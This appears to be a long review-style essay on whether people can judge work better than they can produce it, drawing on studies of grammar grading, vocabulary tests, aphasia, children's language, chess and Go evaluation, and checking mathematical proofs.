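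Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, whose official ratings are based on their results. On average, the players thought their true strength was 89 points above their rating. A player who really was 89 points stronger would expect to score about five points in eight games against an opponent with the same rating. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top players were about right. A year later, only 11.3 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. Players could see how good they were from their ratings without needing to understand chess, so their overconfidence looks more like optimism than an inability to judge chess. The study didn't ask them to judge anyone else's moves.

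### Recognizing work better than one's own

Kruger and Dunning recall the psychologist Richard Nisbett saying of his colleague Amos Tversky that the sooner you saw Tversky was smarter than you, the smarter you must be. Dunning has since made this idea a larger part of his argument. In the summary of a talk, he describes the "predicament of the flawed evaluator", who has to judge other people's knowledge despite gaps in their own. *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of research on the Dunning-Kruger effect, concludes that most people fail to recognize superior ideas and genius in others.

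Whether this follows from the shared-knowledge argument depends on how knowledge is distributed. Suppose a grader knows ten of twenty grammar rules, has a mistaken belief about each of the other ten, and marks an answer right whenever it matches their own. Two students take a test with one question on each rule. A student who doesn't know a rule shares the grader's mistake half the time.

| Student's true score | Grade if people know different rules | Grade if everyone learns the rules in the same order |
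|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 14 |
| 18 | 9.5 | 11 |

If people learn different rules, the ten that the grader knows are a fair sample of all twenty. The better student gets more of them right and receives the higher grade, but the gap between the students shrinks from six marks to one and a half. If everyone learns the rules in the same order, both students know all ten of the grader's rules and differ only on questions that the grader gets wrong. The better student then disagrees with the grader more often and gets the lower grade. A grader who knew which questions they couldn't answer could ignore them, but would then have to give both students the same grade.

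The weak graders at Cornell gave grades that correlated positively with the tests' actual scores, even though most of the tests were better than their own. This suggests that knowledge of grammar is at least partly scattered, so people who do badly overall may still know some rules that better test-takers miss. Weak graders may do worse in subjects where people have to learn one thing before another, such as arithmetic before algebra.

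Other experiments also suggest that people's judgement fails where they lack particular knowledge. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a recording with an instructor. The students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. Students caught 92 per cent of the mistakes with gloves, but only 15 per cent of those with swabs. They knew how to look for mistakes, but mostly didn't know what a mistake with a swab looked like.

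Omissions are even harder to recognize, as the argument from search implies. In an experiment by Caputo and Dunning, people searched grids of letters for words. Anyone who can spell can confirm that "knife" is in a grid once somebody points to it. But people guessed that they had missed 18 words on average, when the true figure was 154. Their guesses were not reliably related to the number they had missed.

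A mistaken theory can do more harm than a lack of knowledge. In Dunning's example, £100 invested at 5 per cent compound interest grows to £265 in twenty years. Many people confidently answer £200, because they add £5 a year and forget that the interest earns interest. McIntosh and Della Sala agree that wrong rules like this can cause genuine overconfidence. Such rules should also make people worse at judging others' answers, since someone who is sure of £200 will mark the correct answer wrong. A person who had never thought about interest might be more willing to listen to an explanation.

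People who lack the relevant knowledge seem more likely to accept bad work than to reject good work. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026) describes continuing research in which one group read scientific headlines and another read the same headlines reversed. For example, one group read that fat has more calories than pure alcohol, and the other read that it has fewer. Since only one version can be true, the shares of people who believe each version should average 50 per cent. The average was usually well above that. People who knew more science were somewhat better at recognizing true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones.

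## Understanding and producing language compared in the same people

In Kruger and Dunning's grammar test, students had to recognize good sentences but never write one. To find out whether people can recognize what they can't produce, researchers have to test the same people on both, which is fairly easy to do with language. A researcher can show a learner of English the word "melt" and ask what it means, or give the meaning and ask for the word. Understanding words when reading or listening takes receptive knowledge, and using them in speech or writing takes productive knowledge. Judging how well a text is written requires understanding it, though understanding alone isn't enough.

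### Words that learners recognize but cannot produce

In 1998 the linguist Batia Laufer compared two small groups of Israeli secondary-school pupils, one a year ahead of the other. To test recognition, she had them match English words to short definitions. To test production, she had them complete words in sentences from the first few letters, along the lines of "The ice began to me___ in the sun". She then estimated how many word families they knew, counting a word and its related forms, such as "melt", "melts" and "melted", as one family.

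| Pupils | Word families they recognized | Word families they could produce | Produced as a share of recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger group | 1,900 | 1,700 | 89% |
| Older group | 3,500 | 2,550 | 73% |

The older pupils were ahead on both tests, but much further ahead on the recognition test. When Laufer had the pupils write essays, the older ones used no more uncommon words than the younger ones. The older pupils could apparently produce many of their newer words only when given a sentence and a few letters as a prompt.

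Laufer and Zahava Goldstein took the comparison further in 2004 by testing 435 learners of English in four ways. From easiest to hardest, the tasks were:

1. choosing the meaning of an English word from several options
2. choosing the English word for a given meaning from several options
3. recalling the meaning of an English word
4. recalling the English word for a given meaning

The order was the same for common and uncommon words. According to *Predicting L2 reading proficiency with modalities of vocabulary knowledge* (2020), many researchers accept a scale like this, from passive recognition to active recall. In *The New Computer Adaptive Test of Size and Strength (CATSS)*, Aviad-Levitzky, Laufer and Goldstein (2019) built a later test on the assumption that anyone who can do a harder task can also do the easier ones.

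In the middle of the list, learners found it easier to choose the right English word, which counts as productive knowledge, than to recall what a word means, which counts as receptive. Having the answer in front of them helped more than working from word to meaning. The argument from search would predict this, since a learner who only has to pick out the right word doesn't have to find it among all the words they know.

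It also means that the choice of tests can make the gap look larger or smaller. In 2008, Stuart Webb tried to avoid this by having 83 Japanese learners translate in both directions, so that neither test offered answers to choose from. He marked the answers once strictly and once with credit for partial knowledge, such as a recognizable but misspelled word. The learners' receptive vocabulary was larger than their productive vocabulary, but lenient marking narrowed the gap.

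Marking can greatly affect the comparison. Suppose Eva takes several tests on the same 100 words. She can explain 60 of them. If the test offers four options for each word, she'll also guess about 10 of the other 40 correctly and score about 70. When asked to write the words herself, she spells 45 correctly and misspells another 12 recognizably. If we compare her multiple-choice score with strictly marked spelling, she seems able to produce only 64 per cent as many words as she recognizes. If we compare her explanations with leniently marked spelling, the figure is 95 per cent.

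Stoeckel, McLean and Nation (2020) point out further problems with tests of receptive vocabulary. Someone who knows "nation" may get credit for the whole word family, including words like "denationalize" that they have never seen. The tests also sample few words. If a learner knows 600 of 1,000 words and a test asks about 30 of the 1,000, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 425 to 775. Comparing word knowledge across languages, as Boone and De Wilde (2026) do for English, French, German and Spanish, also requires tests that are equally hard in each language, which is difficult to achieve.

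Learners seem to recognize more words than they can produce, though how many more is much less certain. Webb's result shows that this gap doesn't appear only because multiple-choice questions are easy.

### Judging sentences after brain damage

The most striking gap between judging and producing language appears in people with agrammatic aphasia. The condition usually follows a stroke in the left half of the brain. People who have it speak haltingly, in short strings of words, and leave out words like "the" and "was". *Inducing Agrammatic Profiles in Normals* (Blackwell and Bates, 1995) gives "No ifs, ands, or buts" as the classic example of a phrase these people find hard, because it consists entirely of small grammatical words.

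Until the 1970s, most researchers thought that these patients understood sentences normally. Then experiments showed that they often relied on common sense. They understood "The apple that the boy is eating is red", since apples don't eat boys, but did badly on "The man that the woman is hugging is happy", where only the grammar shows who is hugging whom. Many researchers concluded that the patients had lost their knowledge of grammar, and that this explained both their speech and their mistakes in understanding.

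Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran tested this in 1983 with four patients who did very badly when they had to understand sentences from grammar alone. They asked the patients only to say whether sentences were grammatical. Wilson and Saygın report in *Grammaticality Judgment in Aphasia* that the patients did excellently, and that Linebarger and her colleagues argued they could not have done so without considerable knowledge of grammar.

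The patients were relatively poor at noticing mistakes in the short questions that English speakers add to the end of a sentence, as in "The little boy fell down, didn't it?" or "John is very tall, doesn't he?" To catch these mistakes, a listener has to compare the question with earlier words in the sentence.

Four patients is a very small group, but other researchers have since found the same thing in English, Italian and Mandarin. Lukatela, Crain and Shankweiler also tested six speakers of Serbo-Croatian, a language in which noun endings express much of the grammar, in *Sensitivity to inflectional morphology in agrammatism*.

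Linebarger and her colleagues suggested that patients can still work out the structure of a sentence but can't get from the structure to its meaning. *Grammaticality judgments and sentence comprehension in agrammatic aphasia* (Wulfeck, 1988) supports a separation of this kind. Wulfeck found that the types of sentence patients had most trouble understanding differed from those they had most trouble judging. If judging were an easier version of understanding, the same types should have been hardest in both tasks.

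In Wulfeck's study, the patients still judged sentences less accurately than healthy people did, and a larger study had a similar result. Fahey, Fridriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Lesion-symptom Mapping of Acceptability Judgments in Chronic Poststroke Aphasia*, played recorded sentences to 25 people who had had strokes and 16 healthy people of similar age. Half the sentences contained a mistake, such as "She are baking an apple pie". Participants could answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, so that trouble speaking wouldn't affect their answers. The stroke patients were worse at detecting every type of mistake. Only nine of the 25 had Broca's aphasia, the type that researchers associate with agrammatic speech, so the study is weaker evidence about that group than its size suggests.

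Grodzinsky and Finkel reported a more serious failure in 1998. Their four patients with Broca's aphasia misjudged 40 per cent of one group of sentences, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but only 13 per cent of another group. They concluded that the patients had lost one specific part of grammar. Wilson and Saygın replied that the first group of sentences was harder for everybody, and their own tests confirmed this. Healthy people averaged 84 per cent correct on the subtle sentences of this kind and 95 per cent on the easiest ones in the study, and patients had trouble with mostly the same types.

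Grodzinsky and Finkel counted "When did John do what?" as grammatical and "What did John do when?" as ungrammatical, but Wilson and Saygın think both are fine. Healthy people agreed with Grodzinsky and Finkel only 60 per cent of the time on such pairs. The patients were scored against other people's judgement, as in the humour study, so some of their "errors" may have been reasonable opinions.

If patients still know the grammar, something else must prevent them from using it. When Blackwell and Bates had healthy adults judge sentences while doing a second task, the adults began to make mistakes in a pattern like that of aphasic patients. This suggests that patients have less mental capacity to spare, and that judging may take less of it than speaking. Blackwell and Bates compare this to a patient who can add two-digit numbers but not four-digit ones, which nobody would take as evidence that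 the brain has a separate faculty for four-digit numbers.

The type of speech problem also matters. In *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia Revisited*, Matchin, Basilakos and colleagues (2021) had 53 stroke patients retell the story of Cinderella, and four experts classified their grammar. The patients also followed instructions in which word order matters, such as "Point with the pen to the book". Patients who spoke fluently but with distorted grammar were reliably worse at understanding grammar, while those whose speech was agrammatic were not.

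People can therefore fail to produce good sentences for different reasons, only some of which also affect understanding. A patient who leaves words out may still know where they belong, just as a coach who can't dunk may know exactly how to do it. Patients who speak fluently but garble their sentences more often have trouble understanding grammar as well.

### People who never learned to speak the language

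These patients show that people can judge sentences they can no longer produce. But they had all spoken normally for decades before their strokes, so their ability to judge sentences may have developed through speaking.

Receptive bilinguals, who understand a language but barely speak it, are a better test. An example is a grandchild of immigrants who follows family conversations in Cantonese and answers in English. In 2011 Sherkina-Lieber, Pérez-Leroux and Johns studied receptive bilinguals in Labrador who understood Inuttitut, the local Inuit dialect, but spoke little or none of it. The participants judged whether Inuttitut sentences were grammatical. They noticed mistakes, though fewer than fluent speakers did, and those who understood the language least well noticed only violations of its most basic rules.

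These receptive bilinguals judged sentences in a language they could hardly speak, which comes close to a direct test of whether judging quality requires the ability to produce it. The test is imperfect because some receptive bilinguals spoke the language as small children. They also spoke English fluently, so they had experience of putting sentences together.

In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described a purer case, an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak because a condition present from birth kept him from controlling his speech muscles. The boy still understood English well enough to follow complicated instructions and to answer questions about a story by nodding or shaking his head. Lenneberg tested the boy's comprehension, not whether he could tell well-formed sentences from bad ones. But the boy must have learned a great deal of grammar entirely by listening.

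### Children who hear what they cannot say, and the reverse

Young children often seem to hear differences they can't produce. In 1960 Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a child who called his inflatable plastic fish his "fis". When an adult asked whether it was his "fis", the child said no and repeated that it was his "fis". He agreed only when the adult said "fish".

The child rejected a pronunciation that sounded just like his own, so he could apparently judge other people's speech better than he could speak. But this is a single anecdote, and later recordings of young children showed that some make a small but consistent difference between two sounds that adults hear as the same. The boy's "fis" may have ended in a sound slightly different from an adult's "s", in which case he was right to reject the adult's version.

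Children can also use words correctly before they interpret them correctly. The linguist Petra Hendriks has studied this with pronouns. Researchers show a child a picture of an elephant hitting itself and ask whether the sentence "The elephant is hitting him" is true. Adults say no, because "him" must refer to someone else, but many five-year-olds say yes. Yet when children of the same age describe such pictures, they nearly always use "him" and "himself" correctly.

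Hendriks and Jennifer Spenader explain this by comparing what each task requires. A child who wants to say that the elephant is hitting itself only has to prefer "himself" over "him" for that meaning. A child who hears "him" has to realize that the speaker would have said "himself" if the elephant were hitting itself. The listener has to think of a word nobody said, much as a reader has to think of an objection an essay leaves out.

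Other linguists blame the tests. Conroy and colleagues argued in 2009 that many experiments made the wrong interpretation too tempting, for example by not giving the child a good reason to think of another character. They argued that children do much better when the story presents both interpretations fairly. Hendriks, Spenader and Smits also found that children interpreted pronouns much better when the preceding sentence made clear who the speaker was talking about. The gap is therefore probably smaller than the early experiments suggested.

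Blackwell and Bates also cite reports of aphasic patients who speak grammatically but have trouble understanding grammar. Sadler's theory rules out good producers who are bad judges, but he was writing about students who revise their work to meet a standard, which a five-year-old doesn't do when saying "himself".

### Understanding a sentence and judging how well it is written

Nearly everyone who hears "The little boy fell down, didn't it?" knows what the speaker means, whether or not they notice the mistake. The patients in Linebarger's study could often do the opposite, detecting mistakes in sentences even though they had trouble working out who did what to whom. Understanding a sentence and finding fault with its grammar are therefore different skills, and judging how well it is written is different again. Consider two ways of reporting the same event:

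- The committee decided to close the library.
- It was by the committee that the decision to effect the closure of the library was reached.

Both versions are grammatical, and any fluent reader can understand them. Readers can tell that the shorter one is usually better only if they know how else the writer could have put it. They also need to know what the writer was trying to do before they can tell when the longer one might be better, perhaps in a comic novel about a pompous official.

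Most of the evidence about receptive and productive language concerns understanding rather than judging quality. In the experiments on aphasia and receptive bilingualism, participants did make judgments, but only about whether a sentence followed a rule. They never had to choose the better of two correct sentences. Someone who can read a Spanish novel but can't write a postcard in Spanish will follow the plot and may notice a wrong verb ending, but may still miss that the dialogue sounds unnatural.

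## Finding and judging moves in chess and Go

Researchers can check a claim that a chess move is bad by using a chess program, or engine, to estimate who is winning after the move. A claim that the dialogue in a Spanish novel is unnatural is much harder to check, because the reader who makes it can only appeal to other readers. Engines now play both chess and Go better than any human, so researchers can score even the judgement of world champions.

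They can also measure how well people produce moves. Every tournament player has a rating, a number that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. An ordinary club player might have a rating of 1,500, a master 2,200 and a grandmaster 2,500. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a win, should be

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

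A chess player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76 per game. If no games are drawn, the stronger player will win a nine-game match about 96 per cent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about chess can therefore tell from the results who plays better, but judging a single move requires more knowledge.

### How a player chooses a move

In a study first published in Dutch in 1946, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that the players first spent about three minutes, on average, familiarizing themselves with the position. A player then thinks of a few candidate moves (moves worth considering) and searches by imagining the opponent's replies and their own answers. At the end of each imagined sequence, the player evaluates the position,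 deciding who stands better and by how much.

Judging is therefore a step in producing a move. Players who evaluate positions badly may think of the best move and reject it, and even those who evaluate well can play badly if they never think of it.

De Groot found that players at every level considered only a small fraction of the possible moves, but that the best players quickly focused on good ones. They may do this by recognizing patterns from earlier games. After seeing a position with about 25 pieces for a few seconds, masters could put roughly 93 per cent of the pieces back in the right place, while players one class below them managed about 72 per cent.

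The psychologist Dennis Holding thought his colleagues overrated pattern recognition, and he attributed chess skill to search, evaluation and knowledge. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that his theory lacked mechanisms that pattern recognition could supply. Both sides accept that stronger players evaluate positions better.

Players also improve on their first ideas by judging them. Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes per position and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. Stronger players' first moves were better, but in complex positions players of all levels tended to find a better move by thinking longer.

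In *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise*, van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2005) used the Amsterdam Chess Test to measure several parts of chess skill separately. Active players chose moves, predicted moves, recalled positions, and answered questions about their chess knowledge and motivation. The data in R Documentation's *Amsterdam Chess Test (ACT) data* cover 259 players. The test was very reliable and predicted ratings well, especially when the scoring took speed into account on easy questions. None of its five tasks required players to judge a move someone else proposed, so the test can't show whether some players are better at judging moves than at finding them.

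### Evaluating positions

In 1979, Holding tested judgement more directly by giving chess players up to three minutes to evaluate each position. The stronger players' evaluations were more accurate. Neil Charness found the same in 1981 with endgames, the last stage of a game, when few pieces remain. No player in either study was rated above 2,000.

Chassy and colleagues tested 63 much stronger players, including one with a rating above 2,800. Each player saw 56 positions from professional games for five seconds each and rated them on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers counted how many steps each answer was from an engine's evaluation. All seven evaluations were equally common, so the expected score of someone with no knowledge of chess is easy to calculate.

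| Who judged | Average rating | Average error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| World-class players | 2,691 | 1.17 |
| International players | 2,486 | 1.39 |
| Masters | 2,314 | 1.52 |
| Candidate masters | 2,106 | 1.58 |
| Someone who always answers "equal" | – | 1.71 |
| Someone who guesses at random | – | 2.29 |

Candidate masters would beat almost any amateur, but their average error was only slightly smaller than if they had called every position equal. Like the weak graders of grammar tests, they may still have put the positions in roughly the right order. The players also had only five seconds, which left almost no time for search, and they did better when there were fewer pieces on the board.

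The correlation between rating and accuracy was 0.66, so rating accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in average error. This is strong evidence that better players are better judges, particularly since even the weakest players in the study were experts. Some of the remaining variance must be due to chance, but some players may judge positions better than they play.

In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne (2004) studied how players judge their own plans. They compared five masters with five players they called experienced novices, from a group with an average rating of about 1,500. The players thought aloud about three positions and afterwards said whether each sequence of moves they had considered would turn out well, badly or neither. A chess engine then checked the sequences that were complete enough to evaluate.

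The masters agreed with the engine on 6.6 of about 12 sequences each, and the novices on 2.4 of about 9. The novices did no better than someone guessing between three answers, who would be right about a third of the time. More than half of the novices' verdicts were too favourable. The masters also correctly recognized more of their plans as bad, an average of 3.2 compared with the novices' 1.2. To recognize a bad plan, a player has to find a refutation, a reply by the opponent that spoils it.

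Ten players is a small sample, and the difference in refutations is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that masters can't be worse at finding them. Each player also judged different sequences. The novices may have been too optimistic about their own ideas, just as many chess players are about their own strength. Giving both groups the same sequences by other players would have better tested whether they could judge someone else's work.

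### A move that looks like a blunder

Légal's trap, named after an eighteenth-century French player, shows why it can be hard to judge a move without finding the right reply. The game begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bc4 Bg4 4.Nc3 g6. Black's bishop on g4 is attacking White's knight on f3, and White's queen is behind the knight. If the knight moves, the bishop can take the queen, which is worth about nine pawns, while a knight or bishop is worth about three.

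White moves the knight anyway and takes the pawn on e5.

A beginner will probably think White has overlooked the threat to the queen. But if Black takes the queen, White's bishop takes the pawn on f7 with check. The black king can only go to e7, where White's other knight checkmates it by moving to d5. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can confirm the checkmate by trying every square the king might escape to.

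That still doesn't prove that White's move was good, because Black doesn't have to take the queen. Black can take the knight on e5 with a pawn instead. White's queen then takes the bishop on g4, so the move is still good, but against a careful opponent it wins only a pawn.

Suppose that on the fourth move Black had brought a knight out to c6 instead of moving the pawn to g6. If White takes on e5 and Black takes the queen, the same checkmate follows. But Black can instead use the knight on c6 to take the knight on e5, where it also protects the bishop on g4. White has then lost a knight for a pawn.

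| Black's fourth move | If Black takes the queen | If Black finds the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn to g6 | White gives checkmate | White is a pawn ahead |
| Knight to c6 | White gives checkmate | White has lost a knight for a pawn |

White's move is therefore good in one position and a blunder in the other. A judge who sees only the move may reject it in both positions, and a judge who also sees the checkmate may approve it in both. To tell the positions apart, the judge has to find the capture by the knight on c6, as Black does during the game.

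As with the formula for primes, a counterexample is easier to check than to find. If someone points out the knight's capture, a beginner can easily see why it works. Weaker players may therefore judge a move much better when they hear the best objection to it than when they have to find that objection themselves.

### Recognizing a better player's move

There is little direct evidence on whether weaker players can tell a stronger player's move from a weaker one when they see both. In many positions, several moves are about equally good, but a few moves can matter a great deal. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) examines what happens when a player secretly uses an engine for a few well-chosen moves. With the white pieces, one such move raises the average score from 0.51 to 0.67, and four raise it to 0.91. By the rating formula, these scores correspond to rating leads of about 120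 and 400 points.

Someone who approved every move in a game might be right most of the time but miss the few mistakes that decided the result. A fair test of judgement would ask people to choose between two moves in positions where one is clearly better.

In an informal experiment in 2023, a weak player rated very roughly 850 had to choose among the suggestions of three advisers rated around 1,550, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. The opponent was a program of about 1,250 strength, against which such a player would normally score about one point in eleven games. The player won, but afterwards thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

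The game shows that choosing a good move and identifying a trustworthy adviser are different tasks. At one point the honest adviser suggested moving the queen to d5, and a dishonest adviser objected that the queen might get trapped there. The player chose a more cautious move, which an engine later confirmed was better. The dishonest advisers also gave mostly good advice in the first half of the game to win the player's trust, so the player could benefit from their advice without knowing which advisers were dishonest.

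In a second game, the gap in skill was larger and the dishonest advisers seemed to have a much greater advantage. The advisers could hardly discuss more than one or two moves ahead with the player, so they argued from general principles instead. In the position with the knight on c6, a principle such as "attack the king before it reaches safety" would favour White's blunder. Two informal games don't prove much, but they suggest that explanations are less useful when the judge can't follow the moves that would support or refute them.

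Very strong players can apparently learn from moves they didn't find. Schut and colleagues gave four grandmasters positions in which AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, chose moves that humans would find unusual. The grandmasters tried to find the moves, studied the program's solutions, and then did better on new positions of the same kind. This suggests that they understood at least some of the solutions, although four players are too few to show how much.

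In a well-known example from Go, experts failed to recognize a good move immediately. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commenting on the second game, called the program's 37th move very strange, and his fellow commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and other professionals came to admire the move. The win didn't prove that the move was good, but it gave them a reason to look at it again.

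Choi and colleagues later found that professional Go players made fewer and smaller mistakes once they could study with strong programs. The improvement was greatest early in the game. Players may have learned to judge positions better, or they may just have memorized good opening moves, which requires much less understanding.

Engines can also be wrong. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, using a strategy that researchers had found with another program. He slowly surrounded a large group of KataGo's stones, and KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late. So a much weaker player can sometimes see a mistake that a stronger one misses, particularly if someone has shown them what to look for.

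### Fields without a winning move

In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won. An engine's evaluation of a position is only an estimate, but researchers can test it by playing the game to the end. There is no similar way to test which of two essays is better. Even in chess, a judge choosing the most beautiful game of a tournament has no objective standard to check the choice against, and someone rating jokes has the same problem.

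The players in these experiments could also see every piece on the board, but a reader may not know what evidence a writer has left out.

Nearly everyone who judges chess positions well has played a great deal of chess, so the correlation between rating and judgement can't show how well someone could learn to judge by studying games without playing. It also can't show how well people learn to judge in fields where mistakes have less obvious consequences. A chess player who wrongly believes a sacrifice works will usually lose the game and can look for the reason afterwards, but a teacher who gives a weak essay a high mark may never learn of the mistake.

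## Finding errors in proofs and scientific manuscripts

Teachers and editors seldom hear about the mistakes they overlook. Researchers can measure how many mistakes people miss by giving them work with known flaws and counting the flaws they report. They have done this with short mathematical proofs and with medical papers.

### Students checking proofs

Validating a proof means deciding whether an argument establishes its theorem. Knowing that the theorem is true isn't enough, because people can write bad arguments for true statements.

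Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, studied eight American university students who had recently begun a course on writing proofs. The students first tried to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too, and two succeeded. All eight then judged four arguments that students had submitted for the same theorem in an earlier year.

| Argument | Correct verdicts at first | Correct verdicts at the end |
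|---|---|---|
| A sound proof | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| An argument full of errors | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| An argument that skips the crucial step | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| An argument for the converse: if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Only 15 of the 32 first verdicts were correct, and Selden and Selden remark that the students would probably have done about as well by chance. That is a little harsh, because students could also say they were unsure, and did so nine times. Of their 23 firm verdicts, 15 were right, which is better than guessing would usually produce but could still be luck.

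The students mostly checked details. One line of the argument full of errors contains four mistakes, but they don't matter because the writer's conclusion only restates the starting assumption. Most students spent a long time trying to make sense of that line without noticing that it was irrelevant. One spent 15 minutes on the argument and then accepted it.

The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked students to explain their verdicts and later had them reread all four arguments. By the end, 26 of the 32 verdicts were correct. One student first accepted the argument for the converse. After some questions about its wording, she thought in silence for 30 seconds and said it wasn't a proof. Nobody had told her what was wrong with it, so she apparently had the knowledge she needed but hadn't used it. A teacher's repeated questions can hint that something is wrong, but the students didn't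 just become more suspicious, since all eight ended up accepting the sound proof.

This small study also compares judging with producing in the same people. The two students who had proved the theorem were the only ones to point out that the fourth argument proved the converse. If proving and judging were unrelated, the same two students would do both only once in 28 times. But at least five of the six students who couldn't prove the theorem eventually rejected that argument, and all six accepted the sound proof. With some prompting, they could judge arguments they hadn't been able to produce. By then they had also read a sound proof, and may have learned from it what the other arguments lacked.

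Having produced a proof could also mislead a student. One of the two successful students had made a false start before finding her proof. She thought the argument full of errors made the same false start, so she misread it.

Eight students are too few to give a useful correlation between writing proofs and checking them. A better test would have a large group do both, with different theorems for each task, so that people wouldn't already know what to look for from having proved the same theorem.

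A person can also reach the correct verdict for a poor reason. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) briefly describes another study, in which Weber and Lara Alcock gave 13 mathematics students a faulty proof that √n grows without limit as n grows. The argument is roughly that √(n + 1) is always bigger than √n, so the values keep increasing and therefore grow without limit. All of these statements are true, but the last doesn't follow from the one before. The values of 1 − 1/n, for example, also keep increasing but never reach 1. Six students rejected the proof, but only two of them gave a legitimate mathematical reason.

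### A false step in a tidy argument

To find the flaw in the argument about √n, a reader has to work out which rule the writer relied on and then think of a case that breaks it. The same is true of a longer argument that Weber and later researchers used. Its theorem is that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes.
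2. Multiply them all together and add 4. Call the result a.
3. Dividing a by 4 leaves a remainder of 1.
4. Every number that leaves a remainder of 1 is divisible by a prime that also leaves a remainder of 1.
5. None of the primes on the list divides a, because each divides the product but not the 4 that was added.
6. So a must be divisible by a prime of this kind that isn't on the list, which contradicts step 1.

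Step 4 is false because 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3.

A reader could find this counterexample by trying the argument on a short list. If 5 were the only prime of this kind, a would be 5 + 4 = 9. If the list were 5 and 13, a would be 65 + 4 = 69, which is 3 × 23, and both primes leave a remainder of 3. Neither list produces the contradiction in step 6.

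Nothing in the argument prompts the reader to do this. The theorem is true, so checking the conclusion won't reveal the error, and step 4 sounds like a standard fact. It becomes true if both remainders are 3 instead of 1, and textbooks use that version to prove a similar theorem. A student who half remembers the textbook proof may trust the faulty one more than a student who has never seen either. But once someone mentions the number 9, anyone who can divide can see that step 4 is wrong.

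Selden and Selden argue that writing a proof and checking one each involve the other, because writers check their steps as they go and readers have to construct small proofs to fill the gaps. But they think a writer usually needs more ideas to come to mind at the right moment than a reader does. The argument about primes fits both claims. A reader has to come up with 9 but doesn't have to invent the number a, which is the clever part.

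### How mathematicians read

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University as they read six arguments on a screen. The arguments were Selden and Selden's four, the one about primes, and one from calculus.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it | Students who accepted it |
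|---|---|---|
| Full of errors | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| The converse | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Primes | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Sound, according to Selden and Selden | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Skips the crucial step | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| Calculus | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

Every mathematician rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes. The students accepted them 52 per cent of the time, almost as often as they accepted the proof that Selden and Selden considered sound.

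The two groups' total reading times did not differ reliably, so the students didn't fail because they rushed. Students spent 55 per cent of the time looking at formulae, compared with 45 per cent for mathematicians. Mathematicians moved their eyes from one line to another about 50 per cent more often, mostly between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, they looked back especially often where a line needed a reason that the writer hadn't given.

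Inglis and Alcock suggest that students may notice where a reason is missing but put less effort into finding it. If so, teaching them to look for reasons should help. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis later gave students a short guide to explaining each line of a proof to themselves, and these students understood a new proof better than students without the guide. The study did not test whether students could detect a faulty proof.

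More effort won't help a student who doesn't know what to ask. In the earlier paper *Unpacking the Logic of Statements*, Selden and Selden argue that students who struggle to work out the logical structure of a statement often can't ask, or adequately answer, the questions needed to check a proof. Someone who thinks a theorem and its converse mean the same thing can reread the fourth argument repeatedly and still accept it.

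Mathematicians aren't always good at describing how they check proofs. Several of Weber's participants said they skim a whole proof before examining the details, but Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians typically didn't look at the last line until half of their reading time had passed. One said afterwards that she usually skims a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. Teachers who base a course on what experts say they do may therefore teach the wrong method.

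### What mathematicians accept without proof

Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged Selden and Selden's arguments and some harder ones. All the arguments were in number theory, and none of the mathematicians specialized in it. Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a statement that needed checking. They accepted the statement immediately, without comment, on 122 of these occasions and after some thought on another 77.

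They constructed a full proof of the step in only 15 of those 77 cases. They gave an informal reason in 33 and relied on examples alone in 19. For instance, one step was that a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 can't be a perfect square. One mathematician proved part of this with algebra, by showing that the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1. Another tried 25, 36, 49 and 64, saw that the remainders were always 1 or 0, checked 24 × 24 and moved on.

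Both were right about the step, but only the first gave a reason that would satisfy a strict reader. The second knew enough to guess which patterns can be trusted in number theory, and said that examples would be less useful in topology, his own field. A beginner who relied on examples in the same way might accept the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

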